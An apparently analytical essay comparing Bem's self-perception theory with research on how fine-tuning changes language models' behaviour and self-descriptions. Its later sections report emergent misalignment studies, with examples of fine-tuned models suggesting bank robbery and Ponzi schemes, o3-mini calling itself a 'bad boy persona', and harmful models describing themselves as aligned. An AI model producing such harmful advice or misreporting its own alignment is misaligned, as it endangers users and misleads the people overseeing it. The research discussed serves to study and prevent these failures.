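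Another possibility is that models overreact to whatever an experimenter varies in the prompt, which in the Putin essay experiment was choice. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) summarises research by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 reproduced 73 to 81 per cent of published main effects and 46 to 63 per cent of interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. The influence of choice on the Putin essays is an interaction. GPT-4's effects were often larger than the human ones, and it sometimes produced significant effects where the original studies had found none. Copying the literature doesn't explain that last result, since a faithful copy would include the null findings.

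Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* that models' answers diverged notably from people's when slight changes of wording greatly changed the meaning of a question. This happened even with Centaur, a model fine-tuned on people's responses in psychology experiments. A model that agrees with people on the standard version of a scenario may therefore disagree with them on a version it was not trained on.

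The most direct test would give a model the same script the 39 laboratories used, including the topic of tuition fees. If choice had a large effect on the model's answers, the model would be repeating the textbook result or overreacting to the prompt, rather than reproducing how the participants responded.

### Theories built into agents

*Kernels of Selfhood* tries to explain the model itself, while *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* uses a model, Google's Gemma 2, as a component of simulated people who follow a given theory. Each simulated person, or actor, has a name, a personality and a store of written memories, and a separate program narrates what happens to them.

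The Festinger-style actor's routine is longer than the Bem-style actor's three questions. It summarises its recent behaviour, lists three attitudes and three beliefs, and checks for contradictions. If it finds an important one, the program records that the actor feels discomfort. The actor then thinks of three ways to resolve the contradiction and stores the most plausible one as a new thought. In one run, an actor named Priya had agreed to praise a dull task for $5 and settled on the thought that $5 was reasonable for a quick favour. An Aronson-style actor follows the same routine but looks only for conflicts that threaten its view of itself as moral or competent. A baseline actor has no theory and just continues the story.

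The researchers ran each actor through three classic experiments, with 50 simulations per condition. The first was the 1959 Stanford study, with payments of $5 and $200 instead of $1 and $20. The second, from 1956, measured how much more people like a product after choosing it over a rival, an effect that should depend on how close the choice was. In the third, from 1975, people waited ten minutes expecting to eat a dead worm, then learned they could measure it instead, and most still ate it.

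| | People | Festinger | Aronson | Bem | No theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dull task rating, small payment (−5 to 5) | 1.35 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 1.15 |
| Dull task rating, large payment | −0.05 | 0.09 | 0.39 | −0.02 | 1.33 |
| Dull task rating, no payment or lie | −0.45 | 0.22 | −0.81 | −0.46 | 0.40 |
| Rise in liking after a close choice | 0.86 | 1.18 | 1.55 | 1.45 | 0.20 |
| Rise in liking after an easy choice | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.29 | −0.50 | 0.02 |
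| Ate the worm after expecting to | 80% | 60% | 78% | 86% | 0% |

The actors based on all three theories reproduced the main patterns, so the results don't show which theory is right about people. The Bem-style actor, which has no step for discomfort, reproduced the payment effect at least as well as the Festinger-style actor. The agreement with the human data also isn't independent evidence for any of the theories, because the researchers kept adjusting the actors and their surroundings until the known results appeared. The Festinger-style actor's instructions even include the statement that people usually rationalise what they have done instead of reversing it. The researchers claim only that each mechanism is sufficient to produce the effects.

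Actors turned the peg task into a meditation exercise, so the researchers gave them a memory of finding it tedious. The actors did not reliably see $5 as little or $200 as a lot, and they were often willing to lie simply because the experimenter seemed stressed, so the researchers had to emphasize the value of the money several times. In the product experiment, some actors objected to consumer technology or capitalism until the researchers defined desirability as "net usefulness" and gave them a memory of having no ethical concerns. The worm led actors to complain about animal welfare and research ethics. Some of this happened because the actors started in a library, which led them to behave like academics.

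Without a theory, Gemma 2 did not show the payment effect, although its training data very probably included accounts of this famous experiment. So training on accounts of an effect doesn't guarantee that a model will reproduce it. GPT-4o may have done better because it is a larger model and was given a different test. The baseline actor's ratings of the dull task suggest that its attitude did change, although the researchers report no change in any experiment. It rated the task 0.40 when it merely described it to the next participant, 1.15 after agreeing to call it enjoyable for a small payment, and 1.33 after agreeing to do so for a large one. The money may have improved its mood, but the increase also looks much like GPT-4o's shift without choice, in which favourable words led to a favourable rating.

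None of these experiments changed a model's weights, so GPT-4o's improved opinion of Putin lasted only as long as the conversation. In the main studies, the researchers switched off ChatGPT's memory feature, which can carry notes from one conversation into another and had caused problems in a pilot. Priya's change of mind about the $5 was also a line of text in her memory, which Gemma 2 reread before each action, so deleting the line would have undone the change.

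## Self-perception theory in people

Daryl Bem proposed self-perception theory in 1967 as another way to explain the dissonance experiments, and he restated it more fully in 1972. He claimed that people learn their own attitudes and feelings partly by observing their behaviour and its circumstances. He also claimed that when people's inner cues are weak or ambiguous, they are in the same position as an outside observer, who has only the behaviour and its circumstances to go on. In one of his everyday examples, a man is asked whether he likes brown bread and supposes that he must, since he is always eating it. His wife could give the same answer about him for the same reason.

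Critics have often had in mind a stronger theory, without the word "partly". Sivacek, in a thesis at Michigan State University, presents Bem as holding that people have no direct knowledge of their internal states and must infer them from behaviour, and calls the theory's value suspect. On that version, a man with toothache would know he was in pain only after noticing himself wince. Bem's 1972 wording avoids this because it says people rely on their behaviour when inner cues are weak, and toothache is a strong cue. But this weaker theory is harder to test, because researchers have to specify in advance which cues are weak.

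### Observers in place of participants

If participants in a dissonance experiment work out their attitudes as an observer would, then real observers should be able to guess the results. Bem tested this with what he called interpersonal simulations. To simulate the Stanford payment experiment, he played 75 students a tape about a student named Bob Downing, who had done the dull tasks. A third guessed Bob's opinion of the tasks from this alone. The others first learned that Bob had accepted either one or twenty dollars to tell the next participant that the tasks were fun, and they heard a recording of him doing it, which was the same for both payments.

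| Average rating of the tasks (−5 to 5) | Participants in 1959 | Bem's observers, guessing |
|---|---|---|
| No payment or lie | −0.45 | −1.56 |
| One dollar | 1.35 | 0.52 |
| Twenty dollars | −0.05 | −1.96 |

The observers expected the tasks to be duller than the participants had found them, but they predicted the main result correctly. They predicted a larger gap between the two payments, 2.48 points compared with 1.40 in the original. They had told no lie and had no discomfort to reduce, so inference alone can produce the pattern. This doesn't show whether the men at Stanford used inference, and the simulated actors built on Gemma 2 left the same question open.

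Critics also objected that Bem's observers did not know what Bob had thought of the tasks before anyone offered him money. An observer who hears that Bob praised the tasks for a dollar may conclude that he had liked them all along. But the Stanford experimenters had assigned the payments at random, so the men paid one dollar had presumably found the tasks as dull as everyone else did and then changed their minds. The observers may have reached the right answer because they were wrong about Bob's original attitude. In 1968 Russell Jones and colleagues told observers the person's initial attitude in similar simulations, and the observers no longer reproduced the dissonance pattern.

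Bem replied that participants may not have their initial attitude in mind either. With Keith McConnell, he found that people whose opinion had just shifted tended to remember their old opinion as close to the new one. Wood (1982), in *The retrieval of attitude relevant information from memory*, cites this as a sign of how transitory such judgements can be. If people really can't recall their old view, an observer who was never told it can fairly stand in for them. But the finding doesn't decide between the theories, because a person trying to get rid of dissonance would also have a motive to forget that he ever thought differently. It is also hard to believe that the Stanford men had forgotten an hour of turning pegs within minutes of finishing.

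There may not even be a single observer's answer to compare with participants' answers. Wegner and Finstuen (1977) found that the results of such simulations depend on what observers attend to. Observers who concentrated on the actor explained his behaviour by his own motivation, and their answers resembled those of participants attending to themselves. Observers who concentrated on the situation explained his behaviour by outside inducements, and their answers resembled those of participants attending to their surroundings.

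### Acts that fit a person's views

Bem's theory differs most clearly from Festinger's when a person's act doesn't conflict with their views. In dissonance theory, views change because such a conflict causes discomfort. Self-perception requires neither conflict nor discomfort, so an act that fits a person's existing view can also change that view, for instance by making it stronger or more definite. The woman who carried the pram had no opinion to contradict and presumably felt no discomfort.

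By the mid-1970s several experiments had failed to decide between the two theories, because each could usually account for the results that the other predicted. Russell Fazio, Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper proposed in *Dissonance and self-perception* (1977) that each was right about a different kind of act. They distinguished a person's latitude of acceptance, the range of positions he finds acceptable, from his latitude of rejection, the range he finds objectionable. A student who wants tuition fees frozen might find a small rise acceptable and a large one objectionable. Self-perception should explain any change in his attitude if he argues for the small rise, and dissonance should explain it if he argues for the large one.

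They tested this by giving some participants an outside source to blame for any discomfort, much as Zanna and Cooper had done with the dummy pill. With that source to blame, participants who had freely agreed to support a position they objected to changed their attitudes no more than participants who had little choice. Those who had agreed to support an acceptable position still changed their attitudes. So discomfort seems to matter when people object to the position they support but not when they find it acceptable, as the proposal predicts.

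This result relies on comparing people who had a choice with people who had little, and in the 39-laboratory replication choice made no difference. Most students in the replication strongly opposed the fee rise, so arguing for it should have been a clear case of dissonance. Self-perception can't explain the small shift in their attitudes either, because the proposal applies it only to acts inside the latitude of acceptance. The most likely explanation is therefore self-persuasion. The replication did not test acts inside that latitude, so it is not evidence for or against Bem's half of the proposal.

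### Weak and strong attitudes

Bem's second claim implies that people who already know what they think should learn little from watching themselves. Shelly Chaiken and Mark Baldwin tested this in 1981 with attitudes to being an environmentalist. They first sorted participants by how well their feelings about the subject matched their beliefs about it, treating a close match as a sign of a well-formed attitude. Participants then filled in one of two questionnaires about their past behaviour, worded to remind them either of things they had done for the environment or of things they had done against it. For example, asking people whether they have ever recycled reminds them of the times they did, while asking whether they always recycle reminds them of the times they didn't.

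Participants with poorly formed attitudes then described themselves as more environmentalist or less so, depending on which questionnaire they had received. Those with well-formed attitudes were hardly affected. The questionnaire had only changed which of their own actions participants were thinking about. Nobody had done anything new or contradicted themselves, so dissonance is an unlikely explanation.

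Wood contrasts two views of attitudes. Self-perception theorists see an attitude as a self-description that a person puts together from whatever outside cues are available at the time. On the other view, an attitude is a stable disposition that draws on stored beliefs and experiences. Wood thinks one framework can include both views and cites Chaiken and Baldwin in support. Their results fit such a framework if participants with well-formed attitudes had a stored attitude to consult and the others had to construct one.

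Holland, Verplanken and Van Knippenberg (2002), in *On the nature of attitude–behavior relations*, tested whether attitudes guide behavior and whether behavior shapes attitudes. They measured 106 people's attitudes to Greenpeace, along with how certain, important and central those attitudes were. A week later they gave them a chance to donate money to Greenpeace and then measured their attitudes again. Strong attitudes predicted donations better than weak ones did. People's later attitudes shifted in line with whether they had donated only if their initial attitudes were weak.

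The second finding is open to doubt because people decided for themselves whether to donate. A man who rated Greenpeace in a hurry might like it a little more than his rating indicated. He would then be more likely to donate, and his second rating would probably be higher too, even if donating had no effect on him. Weak attitudes were also less stable over time, which leaves more room for this kind of error.

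M. Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed in 2010 that the standard experiment on how choosing affects liking can give its usual result even when choosing has no effect. People rate a set of paintings, choose between two that they rated about equally, and rate them all again. The chosen painting usually rises and the rejected one falls. Chen and Risen had another group give both ratings before choosing. The painting they later chose still tended to rise between the two ratings, and the one they later rejected to fall, although they hadn't yet made the choice. The choice had merely revealed which painting they liked better. To show that an act changes an attitude, an experimenter has to decide which act people believe they performed.

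### Choices that people never made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, did this with a card trick. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at once in only 46 of these 354 trials, or 13 per cent. Including swaps they reported afterwards, they detected no more than 26 per cent. They did no better when the two faces were less alike. The researchers call this failure "choice blindness".

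Participants explained these choices as confidently as their real ones, and in as much detail. Some praised features that only the wrong face had, so they must have made up the reason on the spot. But others kept some trace of their original preference after the swap. They gave reasons that fitted only the face they had chosen, such as her smile, when the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn.

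This is hard to explain if people simply look inside themselves and report what they find. It is also hard to explain with dissonance theory, because someone who doesn't notice the swap has no contradiction to be uncomfortable about. Bem's theory explains it more easily. The participant sees the photograph in her hand, believes that she picked it, and looks for a reason, much as an onlooker would.

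Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) later tested whether the false choice also affects people's later preferences, in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*. Forty participants went through the pairs, with three swaps each, and then chose again from the same pairs without any swaps. They picked the same face again 93.3 per cent of the time when there had been no swap, and 56.6 per cent of the time after a swap, including trials in which they had noticed it. When they hadn't noticed the swap, they returned to their original choice in 43.8 per cent of trials, so more often than not they now chose the face they had first rejected.

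Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, repeated the procedure on a computer with 32 people in Singapore. Participants noticed 16.9 per cent of the swaps at once, close to the original 13 per cent, though by the end three-quarters of them had reported some problem of this kind. Taya and colleagues also pointed out that in the earlier ratings the supposedly chosen face had always come first, so participants giving quick answers could have produced the effect by scoring the first face higher. Their own participants rated the faces one at a time in random order, about six minutes after choosing.

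The effect survived this change, but it was smaller. People rated the face they had really chosen above the rejected one by 0.68 standard deviations when they had only chosen, by 0.91 when they had also explained their choice, and by 0.38 when they had explained a swapped choice. The swap therefore weakened people's average preference for the face they had picked but did not reverse it. When 25 of the participants rated the faces again about two weeks later, the three differences were 0.54, 0.58 and 0.55, and the effect had disappeared.

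*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports shifts in political opinions that were still present after a week, though such opinions might seem harder to move than a preference between two strangers' faces. In the first experiment, 140 people in Sweden marked on a tablet how far they agreed with 12 statements about health care, education and the environment. The software then moved two of their answers to the opposite side of the scale, and participants went over four answers, including those two, with the experimenter. They could correct any answer, and they corrected about half of the altered ones. Their attitudes still shifted towards the false answers, and a second experiment with 232 people found the same.

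Half the participants had only confirmed where their mark was and what it meant, while the rest had also explained their reasons. The attitudes of those who gave reasons shifted considerably more. This difference helps to separate self-perception from self-persuasion, which the tuition-fee experiment could not do. People who only confirm an answer have little opportunity to persuade themselves, so their smaller shift is the better evidence for self-perception. The extra shift in the other group probably comes from thinking up arguments. The researchers add in Scientific American that people who believe an opinion is already their own have no motive to defend themselves against it, and so can consider its merits.

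Even the smaller shift may not come from observing an act. The tablet gave participants a false record of their opinion, and some may have trusted the record over their memory. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan ran a cleaner test of whether the act matters, described in *I Choose, Therefore I Like*. Participants believed they were choosing between options that flashed up too briefly to see, but the options were dummies and the choice was arbitrary. They later liked the "chosen" option more, but only if they thought that they, and not a computer, had made the choice. This resembles the result for the language model that kept its first answer until experimenters attributed the answer to another model.

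Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, found that people very confidently rejected the outcome they had wanted when they had reached it by making the wrong movement, and that this changed their later preferences. The participants seem to have relied more on how they had moved their hand than on which face they liked.

Choice blindness doesn't always mean that preferences have changed. In *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, which used choices about investments and pensions, 62 per cent of the responses from people who missed the swap still fitted their initial preferences, and only 20 per cent implied a significant change. Indifference doesn't fully explain choice blindness either. In a study reported in The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, shoppers tasted jams and smelled teas, and an attempt to make them care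 more about their choice did not help them notice a swap.

### When an act is informative

Bem gave no formula, but Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence, shows roughly when his theory expects an act to change a self-description. For the woman at the station, it is

odds of being helpful after the act = odds before × P(act | helpful) / P(act | not helpful)

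First, she needs to notice or remember an act to put into the formula. She need not have done it, as the card trick shows, as long as she believes she did. If she carried the pram while thinking about something else and then forgot doing so, her view of herself should stay the same.

The formula also shows why her prior view has to be weak. Suppose helpful people would carry the pram 60 per cent of the time and other people 20 per cent, so the ratio is 3. If she has no idea whether she is helpful, the act raises the probability she gives to being helpful from 50 per cent to 75. If she starts at 95 per cent, the act raises it only to 98. If she starts at 5 per cent, the act raises it to about 14, and she will probably go on describing herself as unhelpful.

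Finally, the act must have no outside cause that is enough to explain it. If the station paid passengers generously to carry prams, perhaps 99 per cent of helpful people would do it and 90 per cent of the others. The ratio would be 1.1, and carrying the pram would raise her estimate that she is helpful from 50 per cent to only 52.

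## What models say about themselves after their behaviour is trained

The formula for the woman at the station also fits a theory of what training does to a language model. Marks and colleagues propose that a model learns from human text to imitate many characters, and that later training settles which of them answers users. They call that character the Assistant. On this theory a training example works like the pram, as evidence about who would do such a thing. The argument has four steps:

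1. Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, teaches it which traits go together in people and fictional characters.
2. Some characters would be much more likely than others to give the reply in a training example.
3. Training on the example makes the model more likely to produce those characters, and less likely to produce characters who would have replied differently.
4. Characters come with all their traits, including how they describe themselves, so untrained behaviour and self-descriptions change too.

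This argument, persona inference, resembles Bem's theory, but the order of events differs. The woman in Bem's example acts, notices what she did and then describes herself. Under persona inference, training changes the character, and its conduct and self-description change together, without the model having to observe its own behaviour.

In one of Marks and colleagues' examples, researchers trained a model to use old-fashioned names for birds. It then answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and claimed that the United States had 38 states. People who used those bird names in earnest probably lived when there were 38 states.

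In Marks and colleagues' account, training leaves the model with a range of possible Assistants, and the conversation narrows the range further. They don't claim that the Assistant is one coherent character, or that it explains everything an AI assistant does. These qualifications are realistic, but they make the theory harder to refute, because any mismatch between what a model does and what it says about itself could come from two different characters.

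### How gradient training could act like inference

In one simple case, ordinary training really does carry out the third step. Suppose a model's probability for a reply is a weighted average over characters:

p(reply) = s₁ p₁(reply) + s₂ p₂(reply) + …

where p₁(reply) is the probability that character 1 gives the reply and s₁ is that character's share. The shares add up to 1, and the model calculates them from logits, as it does with token probabilities. The derivative of log p(reply) with respect to the logit of character k is then

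r_k − s_k, where r_k = s_k p_k(reply) / p(reply)

By Bayes' rule, r_k is the probability that character k wrote the reply. Each training step therefore moves the shares towards the probabilities an onlooker would assign after reading the reply.

Suppose a malicious programmer has a share of 0.01 and writes insecure code half the time, while a helpful programmer has a share of 0.99 and writes it 1 per cent of the time. The probability that the malicious programmer wrote a given piece of insecure code is 0.005 / 0.0149, or about 0.34. The push on that character's logit is about 0.33, which is large for a starting share of 0.01.

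But the helpful programmer is still the more likely author, with a probability of 0.66, so training also pushes that character towards writing insecure code, in proportion to that probability. If this is the larger effect, the model writes bad code and still describes itself as helpful. Persona inference requires the shares to change more than the characters do, and the loss doesn't guarantee that. Real models also don't store a list of characters with shares, so the calculation shows only that gradient training can act like inference.

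### Shared directions

A rival account uses directions in the model's activations instead of characters. Activations are the thousands of numbers that each layer of a model produces as the model reads text, and a direction is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases in those numbers. Anthropic's *persona vectors* reports directions that control a model's character traits. If wrong trivia answers and the statement "I am harmful" both depend on the same direction, training on the answers will make the statement more likely, regardless of why they share it.

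The two accounts often predict the same thing. If a model stores a character as a direction, persona inference explains why two behaviours share that direction, and the direction explains how changing one behaviour changes the other. The accounts make different predictions when training links behaviours that no sensible reader would connect, or when the same examples affect other behaviours differently depending on which part of the model changes.

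*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that the choice of layers to train affects how an unsafe persona spreads to unfamiliar prompts. The researchers fine-tuned models on the persona, in some runs changing only three consecutive layers. They then measured how often it appeared on prompts like the training prompts and on unfamiliar ones. The rate on unfamiliar prompts rose more steeply with the rate on training-like prompts when they changed early layers than when they changed deep ones. The training examples are equally good evidence about their author in both cases, so persona inference alone would not predict the difference.

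### The misaligned persona feature

The best evidence for characters inside a model comes from emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o trained to give incorrect advice about car maintenance. When a user asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the model listed robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting first.

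The researchers looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many, often interpretable features. One feature became much more active after training on incorrect answers than on correct ones. In the pre-training text, it responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a war criminal or a villain in a story. When the researchers added this feature's direction to the original model's activations, the model gave misaligned answers. Subtracting it from the activations of misaligned models reduced the misalignment, almost completely in models trained on insecure code but less in those trained on bad legal information.

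The feature is both a direction and a type of character, so it fits both accounts. It supports the first step of persona inference, since the model apparently learned the feature from text about people. However, the researchers built their autoencoder from the activations of the base model, before any training as an assistant, so it could find only features that already existed, not those that fine-tuning created.

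Emergent misalignment also occurs in reinforcement learning. OpenAI rewarded its reasoning model o3-mini for incorrect answers. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy persona", though nobody had trained it on that description.

The misalignment was easy to undo. Wang, la Tour and colleagues (2026) report in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, the full paper on this research, that a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. For the model trained on insecure code, 120 examples of secure code were enough. If training added up evidence as Bayes' rule does, 120 good examples should barely offset thousands of bad ones, and Vaugrante and colleagues used 6,000 examples of insecure code to misalign their own models. The calculation with shares doesn't explain the result either. Once the malicious programmer's share has reached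 0.99, a piece of secure code lowers that character's logit by only about 0.01, which is as little as another piece of insecure code would raise it.

### Self-reports that follow behaviour

Before anyone asked misaligned models to rate themselves, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) studied a more limited kind of self-report. According to Vaugrante and colleagues' summary, Betley's team fine-tuned models to make high-risk decisions or to write insecure code. The models could then describe these behaviours, although their training contained only examples of them and the prompt contained none. Researchers call this behavioural self-awareness.

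A model that calls itself a risk-taker after being trained to take risks resembles a man who notices that he is always eating brown bread and concludes that he likes it. But persona inference explains the result equally well, since a character who takes risks would also call itself a risk-taker. So the result shows that training a model's behaviour can change how it describes itself, but not that self-observation caused the change.

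A harder test is whether self-reports keep following behaviour as training changes it. Vaugrante and colleagues compared 15 models: three sizes of GPT-4.1 before training, after misalignment by trivia or by code, and after retraining on good examples. They measured harmful conduct, self-rated harmfulness and harmful intentions, which they tested by asking models to choose between options such as avoiding harm and accepting it if it served their goals. The correlations, calculated from the models' rank order, were:

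| | Correlation across 15 models |
|---|---|
| Conduct and self-rating | 0.79 |
| Intentions and self-rating | 0.89 |
| Conduct and intentions | 0.90 |

These correlations are high, but the 15 models are not 15 independent cases. The three untrained models scored low on everything and the misaligned ones scored higher, which is enough to produce a strong correlation even if self-ratings don't track differences among the misaligned models. The smallest model trained on code is an exception, because its harmfulness rose slightly after retraining, from 0.21 to 0.23.

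Some of the rise in self-ratings could also be noise. A model answering at random would score 0.5, while a well-behaved model scores near zero. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, asked models to play 100 personas and rate 30 statements about moral values, ten times each. Training on insecure code cut the consistency of repeated answers by 75 per cent on average. Training on secure code cut it by 60 per cent, so most of this loss comes from fine-tuning in general.

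Vaugrante's models trained on insecure code rated their own harmfulness at 0.36, which may partly reflect less reliable answers. That explanation fits the trivia models less well, because they rated themselves at 0.62 and chose the harmful intention often enough to average 0.92, well above what random answers would give.

Costa and Vicente's results also complicate persona inference. If training only selected a different character, the model should still play the others as well as before. But when GPT-4o played 100 roles, the share of its ratings that were the most extreme rose from 19 per cent to 73 per cent after training on insecure code, compared with 48 per cent after training on secure code. In Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, the activations for different personas varied along fewer directions after training on insecure code. General knowledge didn't measurably decline. Harmful training seems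 to make the model play all its characters more crudely, in addition to any change in which character it adopts as the Assistant.

### Harmful models that call themselves aligned

In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad example. They then gave each resulting model descriptions of two AI systems, one clearly aligned and one clearly misaligned, and asked it to choose which it resembled more.

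Models trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports chose the misaligned system in 96 to 100 per cent of runs, while those trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice chose the aligned system every time. Yet the worst of ten replies to each prompt was harmful for 65 per cent of prompts with the insecure-code model, 97 per cent with the security-advice model and 92 per cent with the legal-advice model. For the models that chose the misaligned system, the figure was 87 to 93 per cent. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B showed the same split, though less sharply.

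The models then saw one of their own replies beside an opposite reply and chose which they would be more likely to give. The insecure-code model picked its own reply 97 per cent of the time when it was harmless but only 14 per cent when it was harmful, so it was mostly picking the harmless text, whether or not that text was its own. The financial-advice model did the reverse, picking its own reply 99 per cent of the time when it was harmful and no more often than chance when it was harmless. Neither pattern suggests that the models could reliably recognise their own replies. In a separate test, models guessed the harmfulness of their own reply only modestly better when they could read it.

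The split is only partial. In a separate self-assessment, which averaged the answers to four kinds of question, the three models that claimed to be aligned scored 0.28 to 0.41 for misalignment, up from 0.04 before training. GPT-4.1 rated itself in the same range, at 0.36, after training on insecure code. A model can describe itself as partly misaligned and still choose the aligned system every time when the only alternative is a thoroughly bad one.

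It is still unclear why some bad examples change the self-description so much more than others. The researchers found that the directions for harmful behaviour and self-assessment were nearly at right angles, so a model could change along one without changing along the other. But this was true of every model, including those whose conduct and self-description matched, so it explains how a mismatch is possible but not why training on bad legal advice produces one and training on bad medical advice doesn't.

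A defender of persona inference could answer that malicious people often claim to be harmless. That would fit the legal model, but then the medical model should claim to be harmless too, and the theory would be compatible with either result. I find the calculation with shares more helpful, because it allows that training may sometimes bring in a malicious character and at other times teach the helpful one to do harm. Nobody has yet identified what in the data determines which happens.

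Self-descriptions can also change without a matching change in behaviour. The researchers trained some models to claim consciousness before training them on bad advice. These models described themselves as more misaligned than models trained only on the bad advice did, but they gave harmful replies about as often.

### Links created by documents

Persona inference assumes that models learn from text which traits go together. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Behavioral Couplings* with characters whose combinations of traits they invented. One, Quanquer, is an alien who studies quantum mechanics to conquer humanity. Another, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. For each character, they trained models on 1,000 documents, such as encyclopedia entries, news stories and extracts from novels, mixed with ordinary web text. They then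 trained the models on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only one of the character's two behaviours.

The other behaviour stayed at 0 per cent after training on the documents alone, and training on the questions and answers alone didn't produce it either. After both kinds of training, it appeared in 23 to 93 per cent of replies, depending on the character and the model. A model trained to show an interest in quantum mechanics began to state that its goal was to subjugate humanity, a new self-description that did not appear in the questions and answers.

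The link was also fairly specific. When the researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on a similar behaviour that the documents hadn't mentioned, such as an interest in chemistry, the other behaviour appeared in at most 10 per cent of replies, compared with 49 to 93 per cent after training on the matching behaviour. However, the documents for one character, Acaciawl, had partly taught the model to be this specific. Acaciawl likes owls and acacia trees, and the instructions for writing its documents specified that anyone who prefers another animal also prefers another tree. Such rules are rarely stated in ordinary text.

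Hahm and colleagues also tested whether shared directions could explain the link. They extracted a direction for the trained behaviour, removed the part that overlapped with the direction for the other behaviour, and added the rest to the activations of a model that had read the documents. The other behaviour still appeared in up to 60 to 80 per cent of replies, depending on the character, so simple overlap can't be the whole explanation. The model may use later layers to connect the two traits, which is roughly what persona inference would require.

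Another of their results fits persona inference less well. They added documents about a new character who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. Training on the rubber-duck style then led the model to recommend whisky in 64 per cent of replies, although no document described a character who both used that style and recommended whisky. A careful reader would identify the rubber duck as Ducky and have little reason to think that Ducky likes whisky. The model seems to have followed a chain of associations instead of settling on one of the two characters.

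### Training on reactions that express a belief

In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) took their prediction from psychotherapy. According to Aaron Beck's cognitive model, the basis of cognitive behavioural therapy, people's core beliefs about themselves shape their immediate thoughts, what they notice, how they explain events and whether they try. The study used three pairs of these beliefs: that one is worthless or worthy, unlovable or lovable, and incapable or capable.

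Wu and colleagues trained ten open models, from 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on one of six beliefs at a time. For each belief, GPT-4o wrote 343 short reactions to everyday events (342 for "lovable") from the viewpoint of a speaker who held it. The questions were the same for every belief, such as what went through the speaker's mind when a bus was late, and at most 1.2 per cent of the replies contained words that named the belief.

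They then gave the models a questionnaire with 96 situations and six possible replies to each, one per belief. It covers eight levels of Beck's model, and the main analysis used the five that the training hadn't touched: statements of core belief, rules for living, coping, attention and memory, and explanations of events. The models didn't write anything. Wu and colleagues calculated

score = (sum of the log-probabilities of the reply's tokens) / (number of tokens)

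for each reply and counted the highest score as the model's choice. Dividing by the number of tokens stops short replies from winning just because they are short.

Before training, the models chose each belief 16.7 per cent of the time on average. After training, they chose the trained belief 31 to 41 per cent of the time at the untrained levels. All five levels shifted in all ten models, but the models still chose one of the other five beliefs most of the time.

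Training changed which specific belief the models chose, not only whether they chose positive or negative ones. Among choices with the same tone as the trained belief, 46 to 52 per cent were the trained belief itself, compared with the 33 per cent expected if only tone mattered. The exception was "unlovable", where training increased choices of "worthless" more than choices of "unlovable". Clinicians sorting the replies also confused those two most often. Models trained on negative beliefs gave misaligned answers at most 0.1 per cent of the time on a standard test, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for models trained on harmful advice. Persona inference would predict this, since feeling incapable is weak evidence of wanting to hurt people.

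The models followed Beck's theory more closely than people did. Wu and colleagues gave 515 adults a shorter version of the questionnaire in Chinese. People who chose a negative belief at one level were barely more likely to choose the same belief at another level than a different negative one. The adults were not a clinical sample, and people can hold several beliefs at once, while each model learned only one. The models may also have learned the theory from writing about therapy, just as GPT-4o may have learned about choice from psychology textbooks.

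### Whose reactions they were

If a training example is evidence about its speaker, the same sentence should have a different effect when someone else says it. Wu and colleagues presented the training sentences in four ways: as the model's own replies, as the thoughts of a person called Sam, as entries in the model's own thought record, and as examples on a therapy worksheet. The table shows how much more often the model chose the trained belief at untrained levels, in percentage points.

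| | Own replies | Sam's thoughts | Own thought record | Worksheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.0 | 16.5 | 13.8 | 11.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.2 | 15.6 | 12.8 | 11.6 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 18.9 | 15.4 | 11.9 | 11.6 |

Persona inference correctly predicts that the model's own replies have the largest effect. But it doesn't explain why Sam's thoughts had three-quarters of that effect in Llama, when they should mainly be evidence about Sam. It also wrongly predicts that a record of the model's own thoughts would have a larger effect than Sam's thoughts, since the record should reveal more about the model. The four versions differed in format as well as speaker, and Wu and colleagues conclude that what matters is whether the model produces the sentences as its own replies, not whether they use the word "I".

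They also asked the models about Sam and about Jordan, who did not appear in the training data. Models trained on Sam's thoughts shifted somewhat more on questions about Sam, and models trained on their own replies shifted somewhat more on questions about themselves. These differences were small, between 2.3 and 3.4 points in two models and 3.8 in Llama. Within each version of the training, judgements about the model, Sam and Jordan changed by similar amounts, differing by at most 2.4 points.

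This is evidence against the idea that the models drew an inference only about themselves. A woman who decides that she is helpful because she carried a pram has no reason to change her view of Jordan. If the models had inferred "I am incapable" in the same way, their assessment of Jordan should have barely changed.

A further check suggests that training had mostly made replies of a certain kind more likely whatever the question, which would affect answers to questions about Jordan too. Wu and colleagues measured how likely each reply was after the prompt "Say something" and subtracted that from its score. In Llama, the shift fell from 22 points to 6.1 and was no longer specific to the trained belief.

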